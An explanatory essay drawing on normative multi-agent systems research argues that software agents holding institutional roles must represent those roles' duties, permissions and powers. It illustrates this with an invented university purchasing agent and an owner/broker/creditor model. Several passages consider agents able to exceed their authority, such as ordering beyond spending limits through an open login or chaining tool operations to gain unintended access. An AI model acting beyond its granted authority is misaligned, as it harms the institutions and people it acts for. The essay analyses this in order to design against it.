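# Software agents in institutional roles: why they need to represent the duties and powers they take on

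## Software agents that hold roles in institutions, and the argument about them

A software agent is a program that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions without anyone approving each step. For example, the user of a travel-booking agent names a city and a date, and the agent searches the flights, weighs price against departure time and pays. In *Norm Governed Agents In CSCW*, a paper on software for people who work together, Liu and Dix (1997) adopted a checklist that was already in use. By that list, an agent runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. An email filter that moves every message with "special offer" in its subject line to the bin does poorly by this standard, because its rule leaves it nothing to choose. Most current agents are language-model agents, which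 make their choices through a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and act through tools such as a browser or a payment system.

A norm is a standard for what someone must, may or must not do, or for what an act counts as. It still holds when someone breaks it. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, observe that everyone accepts it when a man speeds to get his partner to hospital in time to give birth, and the speed limit on that road stays the same. A device that capped the car's engine would differ from a norm because it would leave no room for a breach. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call norms soft constraints because people can break them, and whoever designs a system with norms has to plan for that. They add that permissions hardly fit the idea of a constraint,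 because permission to open a file does not restrict anybody.

An institution is a lasting system of norms that creates roles and determines what each act counts as within it. At an auction, for instance, a raised hand counts as a bid if the rules allow that person to bid. In ordinary speech, the word also covers the people and the building. *Modelling Organisations As Electronic Institutions* (Bibu, 2019) distinguishes an institution, which concerns what participants can do, from an organisation, which concerns who does it. A university is both, because it consists of statutes and regulations as well as the people who work under them.

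A role is a position in an institution, with duties, permissions and powers that belong to the position and not to the person or program filling it. A power here is the ability to act in a way that changes what somebody must or may do, as when a signature binds an employer to pay. Dignum and Dignum give the example of a secretary. The boss can ask the secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, because looking after meetings is part of the job, but cannot ask for coffee to be brought to the boss's home, because that falls outside the role.

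### Where the argument comes from

The argument grew out of research on programs that would enter marketplaces and organisations their designers did not control. In the late 1990s researchers borrowed from law and from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Liu and Dix wanted office software to take over parts of a job within its user's authority, and they asked whether such software understands norms or merely obeys orders. Dignum (1999), in *Autonomous agents with norms*, sorted an agent's norms into private, contract and convention levels and outlined an agent design that included them. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, worked instead from commitments, the duties one party owes another. The hard case was the open agent society, described by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*. Outsiders do not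 know how its members work inside, the members need not share an aim, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, concluded that designers should specify an organisation's roles and norms separately from the agents that fill the roles. They also wanted the norms written explicitly, because regulations change and a rule buried in a chain of old design decisions is very hard to find and update. Researchers differed on where to put the written norms. Artikis and colleagues put them in the specification of the society and described only behaviour visible from outside. A paper by d'Inverno and co-authors put them in the agent, and held that agents can take part if they can represent and fulfil norms and recognise authority.

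The question has returned because developers now build agents on language models, and researchers are trying those agents out in organisational jobs. Dignum and Dignum compare the older research with today's agents in a table, which lists norms, institutions and roles as "Not modeled" in today's agents. That is a broad claim about a large field, and several projects have since taken up the subject. The form of the norms has also changed. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), older systems relied on rigid logical rules meant to make behaviour verifiable, while language-model agents work from norms in ordinary language. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tests eight models as conference program chair, judge and parliamentary committee chair over 12,392 runs. Some runs give the model only a title and a task, and others add a short list of the role's duties. *DiscernBench*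 (2026) includes a "policy agent" that judges only whether another agent would exceed its role or authority by complying with a request. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer agent must infer an unstated norm of conversation from the behaviour of agents that already know it. These projects are experiments with simulated jobs, whereas Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, start from a real incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They warn that agents with authority to use tools for a task may string operations together and gain access that the designers never intended.

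### An invented example: the purchasing agent

Suppose that a university department uses a language-model agent to buy its equipment, under rules of a familiar kind. The agent may place orders of up to €5,000, but it must obtain three quotes for any order above €1,000. It may not approve an order it raised itself, and it must report conflicts of interest to the finance officer.

A laboratory needs a freezer by Friday. Two suppliers have sent quotes, the better one at €3,200, and a third has not replied. The department has also told the agent to keep costs down and deliver quickly, so the obvious move is to order at once, but the role requires a third quote first. The supplier's website would not prevent the order, since it accepts any order from anyone with the department's login, even one for €9,000. Even in a routine case like this one, the agent is able to do things that its role does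 not allow.

The four rules also require different amounts of judgement. A payment system can compare an amount with €5,000. Counting quotes is nearly as easy, unless two of the three suppliers have the same owner. A conflict of interest may arise because the head of the laboratory is married to one of the bidders, and the order form has no field for that.

### The argument in five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction, because none of these works sets it out step by step. Here, an agent "represents" a norm if it holds information about the norm in a form that it uses when it chooses. A copy of the purchasing rules on a server does not count if the agent never opens it.

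1. A role carries duties, permissions and powers that belong to the position.
2. These norms bind whoever takes on the role, whatever other goals that person or program has.
3. Controls outside the agent cannot secure all of these norms, so the agent must represent them and choose in their light.
4. The norms can guide an agent that represents them.
5. Institutions can hold conduct to account and oversee it only if people can trace acts to the norms of a role.

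Conclusion: agents acting in roles must be able to represent the rights and duties of those roles.

The conclusion is stronger than what d'Inverno and co-authors claimed, which is that the ability to represent and fulfil norms, along with recognising authority, is *enough* for an agent to take part in a society of agents. The argument needs that ability to be necessary, and it relies mostly on the claim about outside controls to show this.

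If the department replaces its purchasing agent with a clerk, the €5,000 limit still applies. More generally, Bibu points out that regulations apply to agents because of the roles they adopt, not because of who they are. But the content of a role may depend partly on its holder, because in the framework of Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues each agent agrees by contract how it will fill its role.

If the norms bind the role-holder whatever its other goals, the purchasing agent may not give up the third quote for a faster delivery. But perhaps only people and organisations are bound. Liu and Dix hold that a user can pass duties to a machine but not liability, and Kollingbaum and Norman treat agents' deals as contracts between the human organisations behind them.

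Outside controls can prevent many violations. Artikis and colleagues describe an automated auction that physically blocks forbidden bids. This is regimentation, which means building a system so that nobody can break the norm. A spending cap would likewise make the €5,000 limit impossible to break, but it would not help with the married bidder. Engineers might also be able to build the whole role into the agent's interface, which would count against the premise. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which whatever fills a role, whether an algorithm, a language model or a person at a keyboard, receives only that role's share of the information and can return only that role's actions.

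It is easiest to see how norms might guide a choice where they leave some discretion. Liu and Dix give the example of a bank manager whose customer has overdrawn an account. The customer's contract permits the bank to charge a fee but doesn't specify when the manager should charge it. The bank's internal rules require the fee if the excess is unduly large and forbid it if the excess is small and the customer is a good one. The manager decides in the cases between these. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) sets similar requirements for a software agent, which should identify the relevant norms, detect breaches and decide whether to comply in view of the consequences. Language models may be unable to do this because, as *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues, they can mirror the language of a role without reliably keeping track of the role over a conversation.

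Accountability means that one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who may judge it and impose consequences. Oversight is broader and covers what people do before, during and after an agent's work to keep its conduct within set limits. When the finance officer asks why the department paid €3,200 on two quotes, the question makes sense only because of the three-quote rule, and a useful answer has to connect the order with that rule. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that the agent itself give accounts and demand them from others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concentrates on the time before the agent acts, when people settle its purposes, the limits of its authority and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. An institution might, however, manage without tracing acts to a role's norms, by making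 the agent's owner answer for results and confining the agent with technical barriers and alarms.

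## What a role contains: duties, permissions and powers

In the invented university, the purchasing agent "may place orders of up to €5,000", and "may" could mean two things. It could mean that the agent has permission to order up to that amount, so an order for €7,000 breaks the rules. It could also mean that the agent has the power to commit the university's money up to that amount, in which case an order for €7,000 is not a university order at all. The premise that a role carries duties, permissions and powers matters only if these two meanings differ. If a power were just a permission, most of a role could be described by a list of allowed operations, which a lot of business software already keeps.

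### What "the rights of a role" can mean

Lawyers had the same trouble with the word "right". *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (Hohfeld, 1913) separated four of its meanings and paired each with the other party's position.

One party's claim goes with another party's duty. Once a supplier has delivered the freezer, it has a claim to payment and the university has a duty to pay. A privilege, which is roughly what other writers call a permission, goes with the other party's lack of a claim. If two freezers meet the specification, the agent may choose either, and the supplier it rejects has no claim that it choose differently. A power goes with a liability, which for Hohfeld means being open to a change in one's legal position and does not imply blame. The university is liable in this sense because the agent can give it a new duty to pay by placing a valid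 order. An immunity goes with a disability, so the chemistry department is immune from the agent's orders because the agent cannot commit the department's budget.

Hohfeld also listed opposites, which show most clearly why permission and power differ. The opposite of a permission to do something is a duty not to do it, but the opposite of a power is a disability, which is not a duty. For example, a guest who recites the marriage ceremony over two friends at a party breaks no rule, but lacks the power to marry them.

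"The rights of a role" can cover claims, permissions and powers. A buying agent has a claim to see a laboratory's specification, because somebody in the laboratory has a duty to provide it. The agent also has permission to prefer the quieter of two adequate freezers, and the power to order one. If the laboratory withholds the specification, the laboratory is in the wrong, whereas an agent that acts without permission is in the wrong itself. If the agent acts without the necessary power, the act may have no effect.

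The premise lists duties, permissions and powers but not claims or immunities. Hohfeld's pairing mostly makes up for this, since the buyer's claim on the laboratory is a duty in somebody else's role, and the chemistry department's immunity is a power that the buyer's role lacks. But the buyer's own duties don't fully define the role, because an agent that knew only those would not know what it could ask of anybody.

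*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes a programming language for norms that covers powers as well as permissions, prohibitions and obligations. Its concepts correspond broadly to those in Hohfeld's framework, where every duty has a holder and a claimant, and every power has a performer and a recipient who is affected by its use. Writing the three-quote rule this way requires specifying whom the agent owes the third quote to, which the English version leaves out. A supplier who lost when the agent collected only two quotes has grounds for complaint if the agent owed the third to the bidders as well as the finance office, but not if it owed it only to the finance office.

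### Rules that make one act count as another

A power depends on a constitutive rule. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative rules, which govern activities that would exist anyway, as speed limits govern driving, from constitutive rules, which make an activity possible, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible. Ruiter (1997) cites Searle's formula for constitutive rules, "X counts as Y in context C", and his chess example, in which an attack on the king that no move can escape counts as checkmate. Regulative rules have a simpler form, such as "do X" or "if Y, do X".

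Under a university rule, clicking "confirm" on a supplier's website from the university's account counts as placing an order for the university. Without this rule, the click could still happen, but it would not create an order. The requirement to get three quotes is regulative because it governs what the agent must do before it clicks.

The formula doesn't fit everything. Roversi points out that Searle gave this form to only some constitutive rules, and that readers commonly miss this. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, by Sileno, Boer and van Engers, reviews several attempts to repair or extend the formula, some of which bear directly on the purchasing agent.

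Frank Hindriks split constitutive rules into the conditions under which an institutional term applies and the consequences that follow when it does. "A confirmed purchase from this account is a university order" states a condition, and "the university must pay for its orders" states a consequence. Hindriks argued that without the consequences the rule would have no practical role in the institution. An agent that represented only the conditions could classify its click as a university order, but could not tell that the click obliges the university to pay.

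Davide Grossi treated counts-as rules as classifications. If a park bans vehicles and its rules count bicycles as vehicles, then the park bans bicycles. The same reasoning applies when two of the purchasing agent's three quotes come from firms with the same owner. If the university counts these as a single quote, the agent has only two quotes and has not fulfilled its duty. Counts-as rules therefore matter for duties as well as powers, because they determine what fulfils a duty.

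Alexander Boer added that an act can count as something its author never intended, as when a thief's act counts as theft. A software agent could unintentionally make an unapproved purchase under the University of Bath's *Policy on authority limits* (2024). The policy requires the Director of Finance to approve orders above £10,000, and it applies that limit to a single item or to a "group of related items". An agent that bought a £7,000 microscope on Monday and its £6,000 camera on Tuesday might well have made one £13,000 purchase without approval, though each order was below the limit.

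### Jones and Sergot's account of power

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot used counts-as rules to define power in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). In their example, a head of department's signature obliges the employer to pay. Similarly, heads of department at the University of Cambridge have authority to sign contracts in the ordinary business of the department, but only for available funds that they are responsible for. Contracts for land or building work must go to other officers. The authority belongs to the headship, not to a named professor, so it passes to the next head without a change to the rule.

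Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, give Jones and Sergot's formula for a power:

EᵢA ⇒ₛ EᵢB

EᵢA means that agent i brings it about that A, and ⇒ₛ means "counts as" in institution s. The rule is therefore that when i brings about A, this counts in s as i's bringing about B. For the head of department, A is the state in which the contract is signed on the university's line, and B is the state in which the university has a duty to pay. A student can also bring about A, but the university has no rule of this form for students, so it does not follow that the student brings about B.

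Jones and Sergot deliberately made the arrow weaker than an ordinary "if … then". In standard logic, whatever guarantees B also guarantees "B or C" for any C. Sileno and colleagues quote Jones and Sergot's example of the problem this would cause. Pronouncing two people man and wife counts as a means of getting them married in the institution, but it would be bizarre to conclude that it also counts as a means of guaranteeing that either they are married or Nixon is impeached.

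Counts-as rules also have exceptions. Raising a hand at an auction normally counts as a bid, but Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a man who raises his hand to scratch his head. They therefore build their version on defeasible logic, in which a rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule or contrary evidence defeats it. Similarly, clicking "confirm" might not count as an order if the supplier's site is running in test mode. An agent that treated the counts-as rule as absolute would then report that a freezer was on its way when it was not.

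They also use a separate symbol, Hᵢ, for attempts. Every successful act is an attempt, but not every attempt succeeds, and inside an institution its rules determine which ones do. On this account, if €5,000 is a limit on power, the agent's €7,000 order is an attempt to put the university under a duty to pay, and it fails under the university's own rules. The law of agency determines whether the supplier could hold the university to the order anyway.

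The purchasing agent raises a further difficulty because it acts for somebody else. In *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency* (2006), Governatori and Rotolo note that a counts-as rule can link a physical event to an institutional act, or one institutional act to another. For example, a contract that one person makes in another's name can have the same effects as a contract the other person made. Governatori and Rotolo consider such representation necessary when the principal could not perform the act directly. A university cannot sign a contract itself, so it needs these rules for every contract it makes, with or without software.

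Sileno and colleagues doubt that any conditional captures the whole "counts as" relation. "Bicycles count as vehicles" is a definition, and applying it changes nothing, whereas raising a hand at an auction creates a bid. They propose that institutional facts supervene on physical ones, which means roughly that the institutional facts cannot change unless the physical facts do. These accounts disagree about the logic of the relation, but none denies that some acts change what people owe because rules give them that effect, which is all the premise requires.

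### Cases where ability, permission and power come apart

Artikis and colleagues specify a society of agents in separate layers for what its members can physically do, what they have the institutional power to do, what they may or must do, and what sanctions apply. In their example, anyone holding a wooden mallet can bang it on the table, but this closes a meeting only if that person has the power to close it. They call an act "valid" when the agent had the power to perform it, though they admit that the word is not ideal.

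The table below applies these distinctions to the purchasing agent, on the assumption that the €5,000 limit restricts the agent's power and the three-quote rule is only a duty.

| Case | Can the agent do it? | Does it have the power? | Is it permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a €3,200 freezer on three quotes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order the same freezer on two quotes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order a €7,000 microscope | Yes | No | No |
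| Draft the €7,000 order for the finance officer to sign | Yes | No, the draft binds nobody | Yes |
| Order the freezer on three quotes while the login is out of service | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent broke a rule by ordering the freezer with only two quotes, but the order is valid and the university owes the supplier €3,200. Artikis and colleagues allow for cases like this because they find no fixed relation between powers and permissions. In some societies agents are always permitted to exercise their powers, while in others it is useful to forbid an act that would still take effect. Treating such orders as valid is practical for the university, because if a missing quote made an order void, every supplier would have to check the university's paperwork before shipping anything.

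The university could instead make the third quote a condition of the power, so that an order placed without it would be invalid. The sentence "the agent must obtain three quotes for any order above €1,000" could describe either arrangement. Somebody has to decide which one applies, because the consequences differ. If the order is forbidden but valid, the university has to pay for the freezer and has a complaint against whoever answers for the agent. If the agent had no power to place the order, the university may owe nothing.

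An act can be permitted without committing anyone, as when an agent drafts an order. Imperial College London's *Financial Regulations* (2024) distinguish approval from signing off for human staff. Approval grants permission and acknowledges that a proposal meets the requirements, while signing off also commits the College to the expenditure through a contract. An agent that read "approved" in a purchasing system and told the supplier that the College had ordered the goods would confuse a permission with the exercise of a power.

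Separating ability, power and permission also gives the designer more than one way to deal with forbidden actions. An automated auction that blocks forbidden bids removes the ability to make them. Artikis and colleagues add that the auction house can instead change the definition of a valid bid so that forbidden ones have no effect, which removes the power. It can also leave both in place and punish the bidder, for instance by withdrawing the power to enter other auctions. The penalty for breaking a duty is then the loss of a power, which a designer could not describe using permissions alone.

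### Owner, broker and creditor

A role's duties and powers can also stop matching what its holder is able to do, even when no one misbehaves. Marino and colleagues show this with a small model inspired by a reported dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. An owner, O, leaves goods with a broker, B, who has a contractual power to sell them for O. O may end the arrangement, and a creditor of B, C, may seize the goods if B becomes insolvent. The model simplifies the law by assuming that, on insolvency, the goods become part of B's estate and B's mandate to sell lapses.

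The physical side of the story is represented as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for resources and conditions. An action is possible only while the tokens it needs are in place, and performing it uses up some tokens and creates others. Selling requires the goods, an instruction from O and an active mandate. O is able to instruct and to terminate, B is able to sell, and C is able to have B declared bankrupt and to seize the goods.

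The institutional side is a list of duties and powers that are in force at a given moment. Events switch them on and off by these rules:

| Event | Comes into force | Lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | O's powers to instruct and to terminate; B's power to sell; C's power to have B declared bankrupt | – |
| O instructs B | B's duty to sell | O's power to instruct |
| B sells | – | B's duty to sell |
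| O terminates | – | B's power to sell; O's power to terminate |
| B goes bankrupt | C's power to seize | B's power to sell; C's power to have B declared bankrupt |
| C seizes the goods | – | C's power to seize |

At the start, the broker has the power to sell but not the ability, because the owner has not yet instructed it. Once the owner does, the broker also has the ability and a duty to sell.

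Marino and colleagues then apply two tests to every situation the process can reach. They call one "operational groundedness". Every duty or power in force must be one that its holder can still carry out, either now or at some later point in the process. The other is "formal institutional legitimacy", which requires that whatever an agent is able to do now, it has a power to do. If M is the state of the tokens and I is the set of duties and powers in force, the tests for this example are:

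- Groundedness: if pow(a, t) or duty(a, t) is in I, then agent a can perform action t in M or in some state reachable from M.
- Legitimacy: if agent a can perform action t in M, then pow(a, t) is in I.

In the general version, a duty or power may cover several alternative actions, and the holder needs to be able to perform only one of them. The broker's power is idle at the start, but it passes the groundedness test because an instruction may still come.

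The process fails in three places. One occurs after a sale. Once the broker has sold the goods as the owner instructed, the duty to sell lapses, but no rule ends the power to sell. The broker therefore keeps the power to sell goods it no longer has until the owner terminates the arrangement or the broker goes bankrupt.

Suppose that the broker goes bankrupt after the instruction but before any sale. Its power to sell lapses immediately. The goods are still available, however, and the mandate token remains because only termination removes it in the original net. The broker can therefore still sell, but without authority. By the same table, its duty to sell also remains in force, so it has to do something it no longer has the power to do. Marino and colleagues have this kind of gap between ability and authority in mind when they cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

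If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker still has a duty to sell them but cannot fulfil it, and somebody had the power to take each step that led there. Marino and colleagues stress that the fault comes from the order of events, not from any single act, so they check the whole process, which they can do before anyone has acted.

The same faults could occur in a purchasing department. The agent could keep authority to spend a grant that has run out, or keep a working login after the department has moved the role to another agent. It could also have a duty to report conflicts of interest to the finance officer, even though that post is vacant.

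The faults need different repairs. Marino and colleagues prove that in their model, changing the institutional rules never changes what anyone is able to do. A new rule can therefore end the leftover power when the sale goes through, but no rule can stop the bankrupt broker from selling. To prevent that, they change the process so that bankruptcy uses up the mandate. Giving the bankrupt broker a fresh power to sell would also pass the legitimacy test, but they exclude this unless there is an independent reason for it, since it would legalise a probable design error. They also require a repair to leave sale, termination and seizure possible, because a process in which nothing can happen would pass both tests.

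The model's rules update duties and powers even when the person acting lacked the power to act. If the bankrupt broker sells, the model cancels the duty to sell, just as it would after a proper sale. It marks the broker's ability as illegitimate but does not specify whether the sale takes effect, and hence whether the buyer owns the goods. Artikis and colleagues do specify this for their meetings and auctions, where an act without power has no institutional effect.

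The model also contains duties to act and powers, but no prohibitions. The freezer order on two quotes would pass the legitimacy test because the agent has the power to place it, so "legitimate" here means only that a power backs the ability. The evidence is one stylised case that Marino and colleagues repaired by hand, and they left efficient checking for later work. Still, the case supports the premise, because it cannot be described without distinguishing power, duty and ability. At different moments, the broker has each of them without one of the others.

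### The objection that a role is an access-control label

An engineer might reply that software has had roles for decades without needing to represent duties and powers. Under role-based access control, an administrator defines a role such as "buyer", attaches a set of permissions to it and assigns users to it. When a user leaves, the administrator removes the assignment and the role stays as it was. This matches the part of the premise that a role's contents belong to the position, and computers already apply it routinely.

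In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt examine how roles are described in an influential access control model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model first treats roles as a way to grant permissions, but then associates them with tasks, responsibilities and qualifications, and defines a role as a job function that confers authority and responsibility. Jones and colleagues conclude that the model's designers assumed role-holders also acquire obligations, but did not develop this assumption.

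That shows the designers had a richer idea of a role in mind, but not that leaving it out made their software worse. A stronger reply concerns what the label can express. A permission in an access-control system lets an operation run, so it is closer to an ability than to a permission in the normative sense. The purchasing agent's login lets it place a €9,000 order, but nobody would infer that it is allowed to. Access permissions cannot express duties either. A list of allowed operations can include "send a message to the finance officer", but an agent that never sends one still complies with the list, even when the head of the laboratory is married to a bidder. Powers are missing too, since write access to a table of orders does not determine whether a new row commits the university to anything.

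One could add a field for powers to the label. Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles (2010) did something similar in a logical model whose "mandators" identify who can exercise a power, for instance any professor who may oblige a student to write a conference paper. Jones and colleagues object that Oren, Luck and Miles identify the holder but never define what exercising the power consists of, and rely on the reader's understanding of English instead. Jones and Sergot's formula meets this objection because it specifies which act by the holder counts as which change in the institution.

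Access control only has to decide whether a request goes through, and a list of operations may be enough for that. A stronger version of the objection is that, although the role contains duties and powers, the university can keep track of them itself and give the agent only access to the operations. This is compatible with the first premise, but not with the claim that the agent has to represent the role.

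## What taking on a role commits an agent to

A vacant post has duties, but nobody owes them until somebody fills it. The second premise is that the norms of a role bind whoever takes it on, whatever other goals that person or program has. This sounds obvious for a human buyer, but less so for a program that did not apply for the job or sign anything.

### Intentions, commitments and duties of a position

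Suppose the purchasing agent plans to compare freezers by energy use before it orders. This is an intention, and the agent may drop it for a better plan. If the agent has told the laboratory that it will send the comparison by noon, it has also made a commitment, and the laboratory may complain if nothing arrives. In 1995, Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished an agent's commitment to its own plan from a social commitment, which it owes to somebody else. The duty to get three quotes differs from both, because the agent never promised it to anyone, and it came with the job and would pass to a successor.

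The plan, the promise and the duty also end in different ways. The agent can abandon its plan on its own, but only the laboratory can release it from the promise. The duty to get three quotes ends for the agent when the university changes the rule or the agent leaves the job.

Singh gave commitments a form with four places, which Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, use to describe whole roles:

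C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. In Günay and Yolum's main example, a member of a conference's programme committee, the group that reviews submitted papers, owes the chair a review of each paper the chair assigns. One of the purchasing agent's duties looks like this:

C(purchasing agent, finance office, request above €1,000, three quotes obtained)

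The commitment is conditional until a laboratory asks for something expensive. The freezer request makes it active, and the third quote fulfils it. The debtor can also cancel a commitment, which lets the creditor down, or the creditor can release the debtor from it.

As written, the formula has a hole. It ignores the order of events, so an agent that bought the freezer on two quotes and collected a third the next day would fulfil it. Günay and Yolum write a prohibition as a commitment to a negative result, and adding one closes the gap:

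C(purchasing agent, finance office, request above €1,000 and fewer than three quotes, no order placed)

Neither formula shows whether the agent made a promise or acquired the duty with its job. Günay and Yolum add this information by defining a role as a label, the conditions that switch the role on and off, and a set of commitments that anyone taking the role must create. The role description names "buyer" as the debtor, and an agent's name replaces "buyer" when that agent takes the role. The formula does not include the agent's other goals, as the second premise requires.

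### Taking on a role and leaving it

Some agents hold a role only briefly, as when a shopping assistant becomes a buyer in one online auction. Dastani, Dignum and Dignum (2003), in *Role-assignment in open agent societies*, therefore asked under what conditions an agent can enact a role, and how the agent must change when it does. One condition is ability. A buyer, for example, must be able to read a quote. A role may also require the agent to hold another role already. Boella and van der Torre (2007), in *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, give the example of a teaching assistant, who must first be a student.

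In the model of Dastani and colleagues, as Günay and Yolum describe it, a role consists of goals and plans. Obligations produce goals to pursue, and prohibitions produce goals to avoid. The agent also has other goals, which may fit the role's goals well or badly. The department's wish to keep costs down fits the three-quote rule, because more quotes tend to turn up a lower price. A preference for quiet machines is unrelated to the rule. Delivery by Friday conflicts with the rule while the third supplier has not replied. The agent needs an order of priority only for that conflict, and the second premise provides one by putting the role's duty above the goal.

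The agent should also compare a new role with the roles it already has. Günay and Yolum consider two commitments by the same debtor to be in conflict if their conditions can both hold at once but their results cannot. A reviewer who must review every assigned paper, but must not review a colleague's, has a conflict if the chair assigns a colleague's paper. The conference can remove this conflict by limiting the duty to papers not written by colleagues. Some pairs of roles cannot be reconciled this way. Under blind review, a reviewer must not see who wrote a paper, but the chair has to see the names to assign reviewers, so the same agent should not hold both roles. The university also does not let the buyer of an item approve it, presumably to prevent fraud rather than because the duties contradict each other.

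In 2004, Dastani and other co-authors divided the life of a role-holder into four operations. The table applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Operation | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enact | Takes on the role | The department makes the agent its buyer |
| Activate | Starts working in the role | A laboratory asks for a freezer |
| Deactivate | Stops working in the role but keeps it | The agent turns to its other job, checking travel claims |
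| Deact | Gives up the role | The department moves purchasing to another agent |

While checking a travel claim, the agent might learn from the form that the head of the laboratory is married to one of the bidders. It is still the buyer, so it should still report the conflict of interest. Günay and Yolum use "active" in another sense, which depends on the institution's timetable. Their reviewer's duties apply from the close of submissions until the authors hear the result, whatever the reviewer is working on. The timetable is the better guide to what binds an agent, because otherwise the agent could escape a duty by switching tasks.

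It is less clear which duties survive when an agent leaves. Günay and Yolum suggest that a departing agent can be free of its conditional commitments, but they find active ones "more tricky". They leave open whether a reviewer who has not delivered a review by the end of the review period has broken a commitment, even though the role no longer exists.

The duties connected with the purchasing agent's role can be sorted by who bears them after the agent is replaced. If the department replaces the agent on Thursday, the new buyer takes on the duties to get quotes for future requests and to find a third quote for the freezer, because these belong to the position. The university must still pay for anything the old agent validly ordered, since the university was always the debtor. If the old agent failed to report a conflict of interest, that failure remains a breach from its time in the role,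 and the new buyer does not inherit the blame.

Confidentiality is different because it has to outlast the role. A former buyer who knows one supplier's prices should not pass them to another supplier, so the rules need a duty that binds anyone who has been the buyer. If the department deletes a software agent but keeps its records, the duty must also bind whoever keeps the records to be of use.

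### Five papers and time for three

An organisation that assigns duties cannot assume that agents will carry them out, because an agent whose own goals conflict with a duty may decide that breaking it is worth the penalty. In *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio therefore have agents declare the responsibilities they take on with a role. Each agent does this by declaring that it has a plan for every event that calls for one of its duties, such as the discovery of a married bidder. They stress that this declaration does not verify that the agent behaves correctly.

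In related work, Baldoni and several co-authors set out five principles for joining an organisation:

1. Agents interact within an organisation.
2. An agent joins by taking a role.
3. It knows the role's powers before it takes the role.
4. It answers only for goals it has accepted.
5. It can declare the resources it needs.

In Günay and Yolum's example, a conference chair assigns five papers to a reviewer who has time for three. The reviewer joined the conference by taking a role, and could find out beforehand what the role involved. The difficulty is determining what it agreed to do. If accepting the role meant accepting every paper the chair might assign, the reviewer owes five reviews and will fail to deliver two. If it accepts papers one at a time, it can take three without breaking a commitment, but the other two have no reviewer and nobody is accountable to the chair for them.

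It helps if agents declare their resources when they take on a role. For example, a reviewer who offers three reviews at the outset gives the chair a reason to recruit more people. But the chair may not know how many papers will arrive, and as Günay and Yolum point out, a role description that predicts three papers per reviewer can turn out wrong. A firm limit of three would protect the reviewer from extra work, but the chair would still have to find reviewers for the remaining papers.

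Once overloaded, the reviewer may be able to delegate. In Günay and Yolum's example, a professor hands a lecture to a teaching assistant, which works only if the assistant can give the lecture and is free at that hour. Agents usually cannot see each other's abilities or schedules, so the professor has to ask first. An agent that can't delegate can make up for the breach later, for instance by giving an extra lecture. If neither is possible, it has to choose which commitment to break. The role may already rank them. If it doesn't, Günay and Yolum suggest breaking the one that takes the most resources, or the one owed to the party whose opinion matters less to the agent. The second suggestion would be a poor rule for a public office, though it may be prudent for a trader.

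Reminding the reviewer of its duty would achieve nothing. Baldoni and colleagues criticise MOISE, a framework for agent organisations, for repeatedly issuing an unmet obligation to the same agent even when the cause of the failure is outside that agent's control.

The fourth principle is hard to reconcile with the second premise if agents can apply it duty by duty. The purchasing agent could then accept the goal of buying cheaply and decline to report conflicts of interest. Baldoni and colleagues avoid this problem for roles by holding that an agent that enacts a role assumes all its responsibilities. The reviewer can refuse to join, or negotiate a limit before joining, but it cannot join and then accept only the papers it chooses.

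### Acceptance or position

Philosophers disagree about why such a package binds anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* (2002) contrasts natural duties, which people owe to everyone, with special obligations, which they owe only to some, such as friends. In *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, Moreau (2023) observes that philosophers now usually picture morality as a set of obligations that need no earlier relationship between the parties. Role duties fit awkwardly into this picture because a duty such as giving a finance office three quotes does depend on an earlier relationship.

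In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function determines the content of the requirement, and the requirement gets its force from the role. Simmons lists citizen, sister and bus driver among the roles Hardimon had in mind. Hardimon was arguing against what he called the standard view, which holds that people acquire the duties of a job by signing on for it, and that the duties of roles nobody signs on for are very doubtful, if they exist at all. He considered this a distorted picture of morality in general. Simmons replied, in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), that a version of the standard view is true and that this is why it is standard.

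On one view, people have the duties of a role because they accepted it. That would explain why a stranger whom a university lists as its buyer without asking her has no duty to collect quotes, however clearly the regulations describe the post. A new bus driver, though, must follow the manual even before finishing it, so a driver's duties seem to go beyond anything the driver consciously agreed to. A defender of the view can answer that the driver agreed to the whole package, including the unread pages. That answer is not available for family roles, since nobody applies to be a sister, yet most people think that a sister owes her brother something.

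Bad institutions are a problem for both sides. The treasurer of a price-fixing ring has precise duties and may have accepted them willingly, yet it would be odd to conclude that morality requires the treasurer to share out the profits. For roles that people do not choose, Hardimon added the condition that the role be acceptable to its holder on reflection. A critic could object that much of the obligation then comes from the holder's reflection rather than from the role, as Hardimon had claimed.

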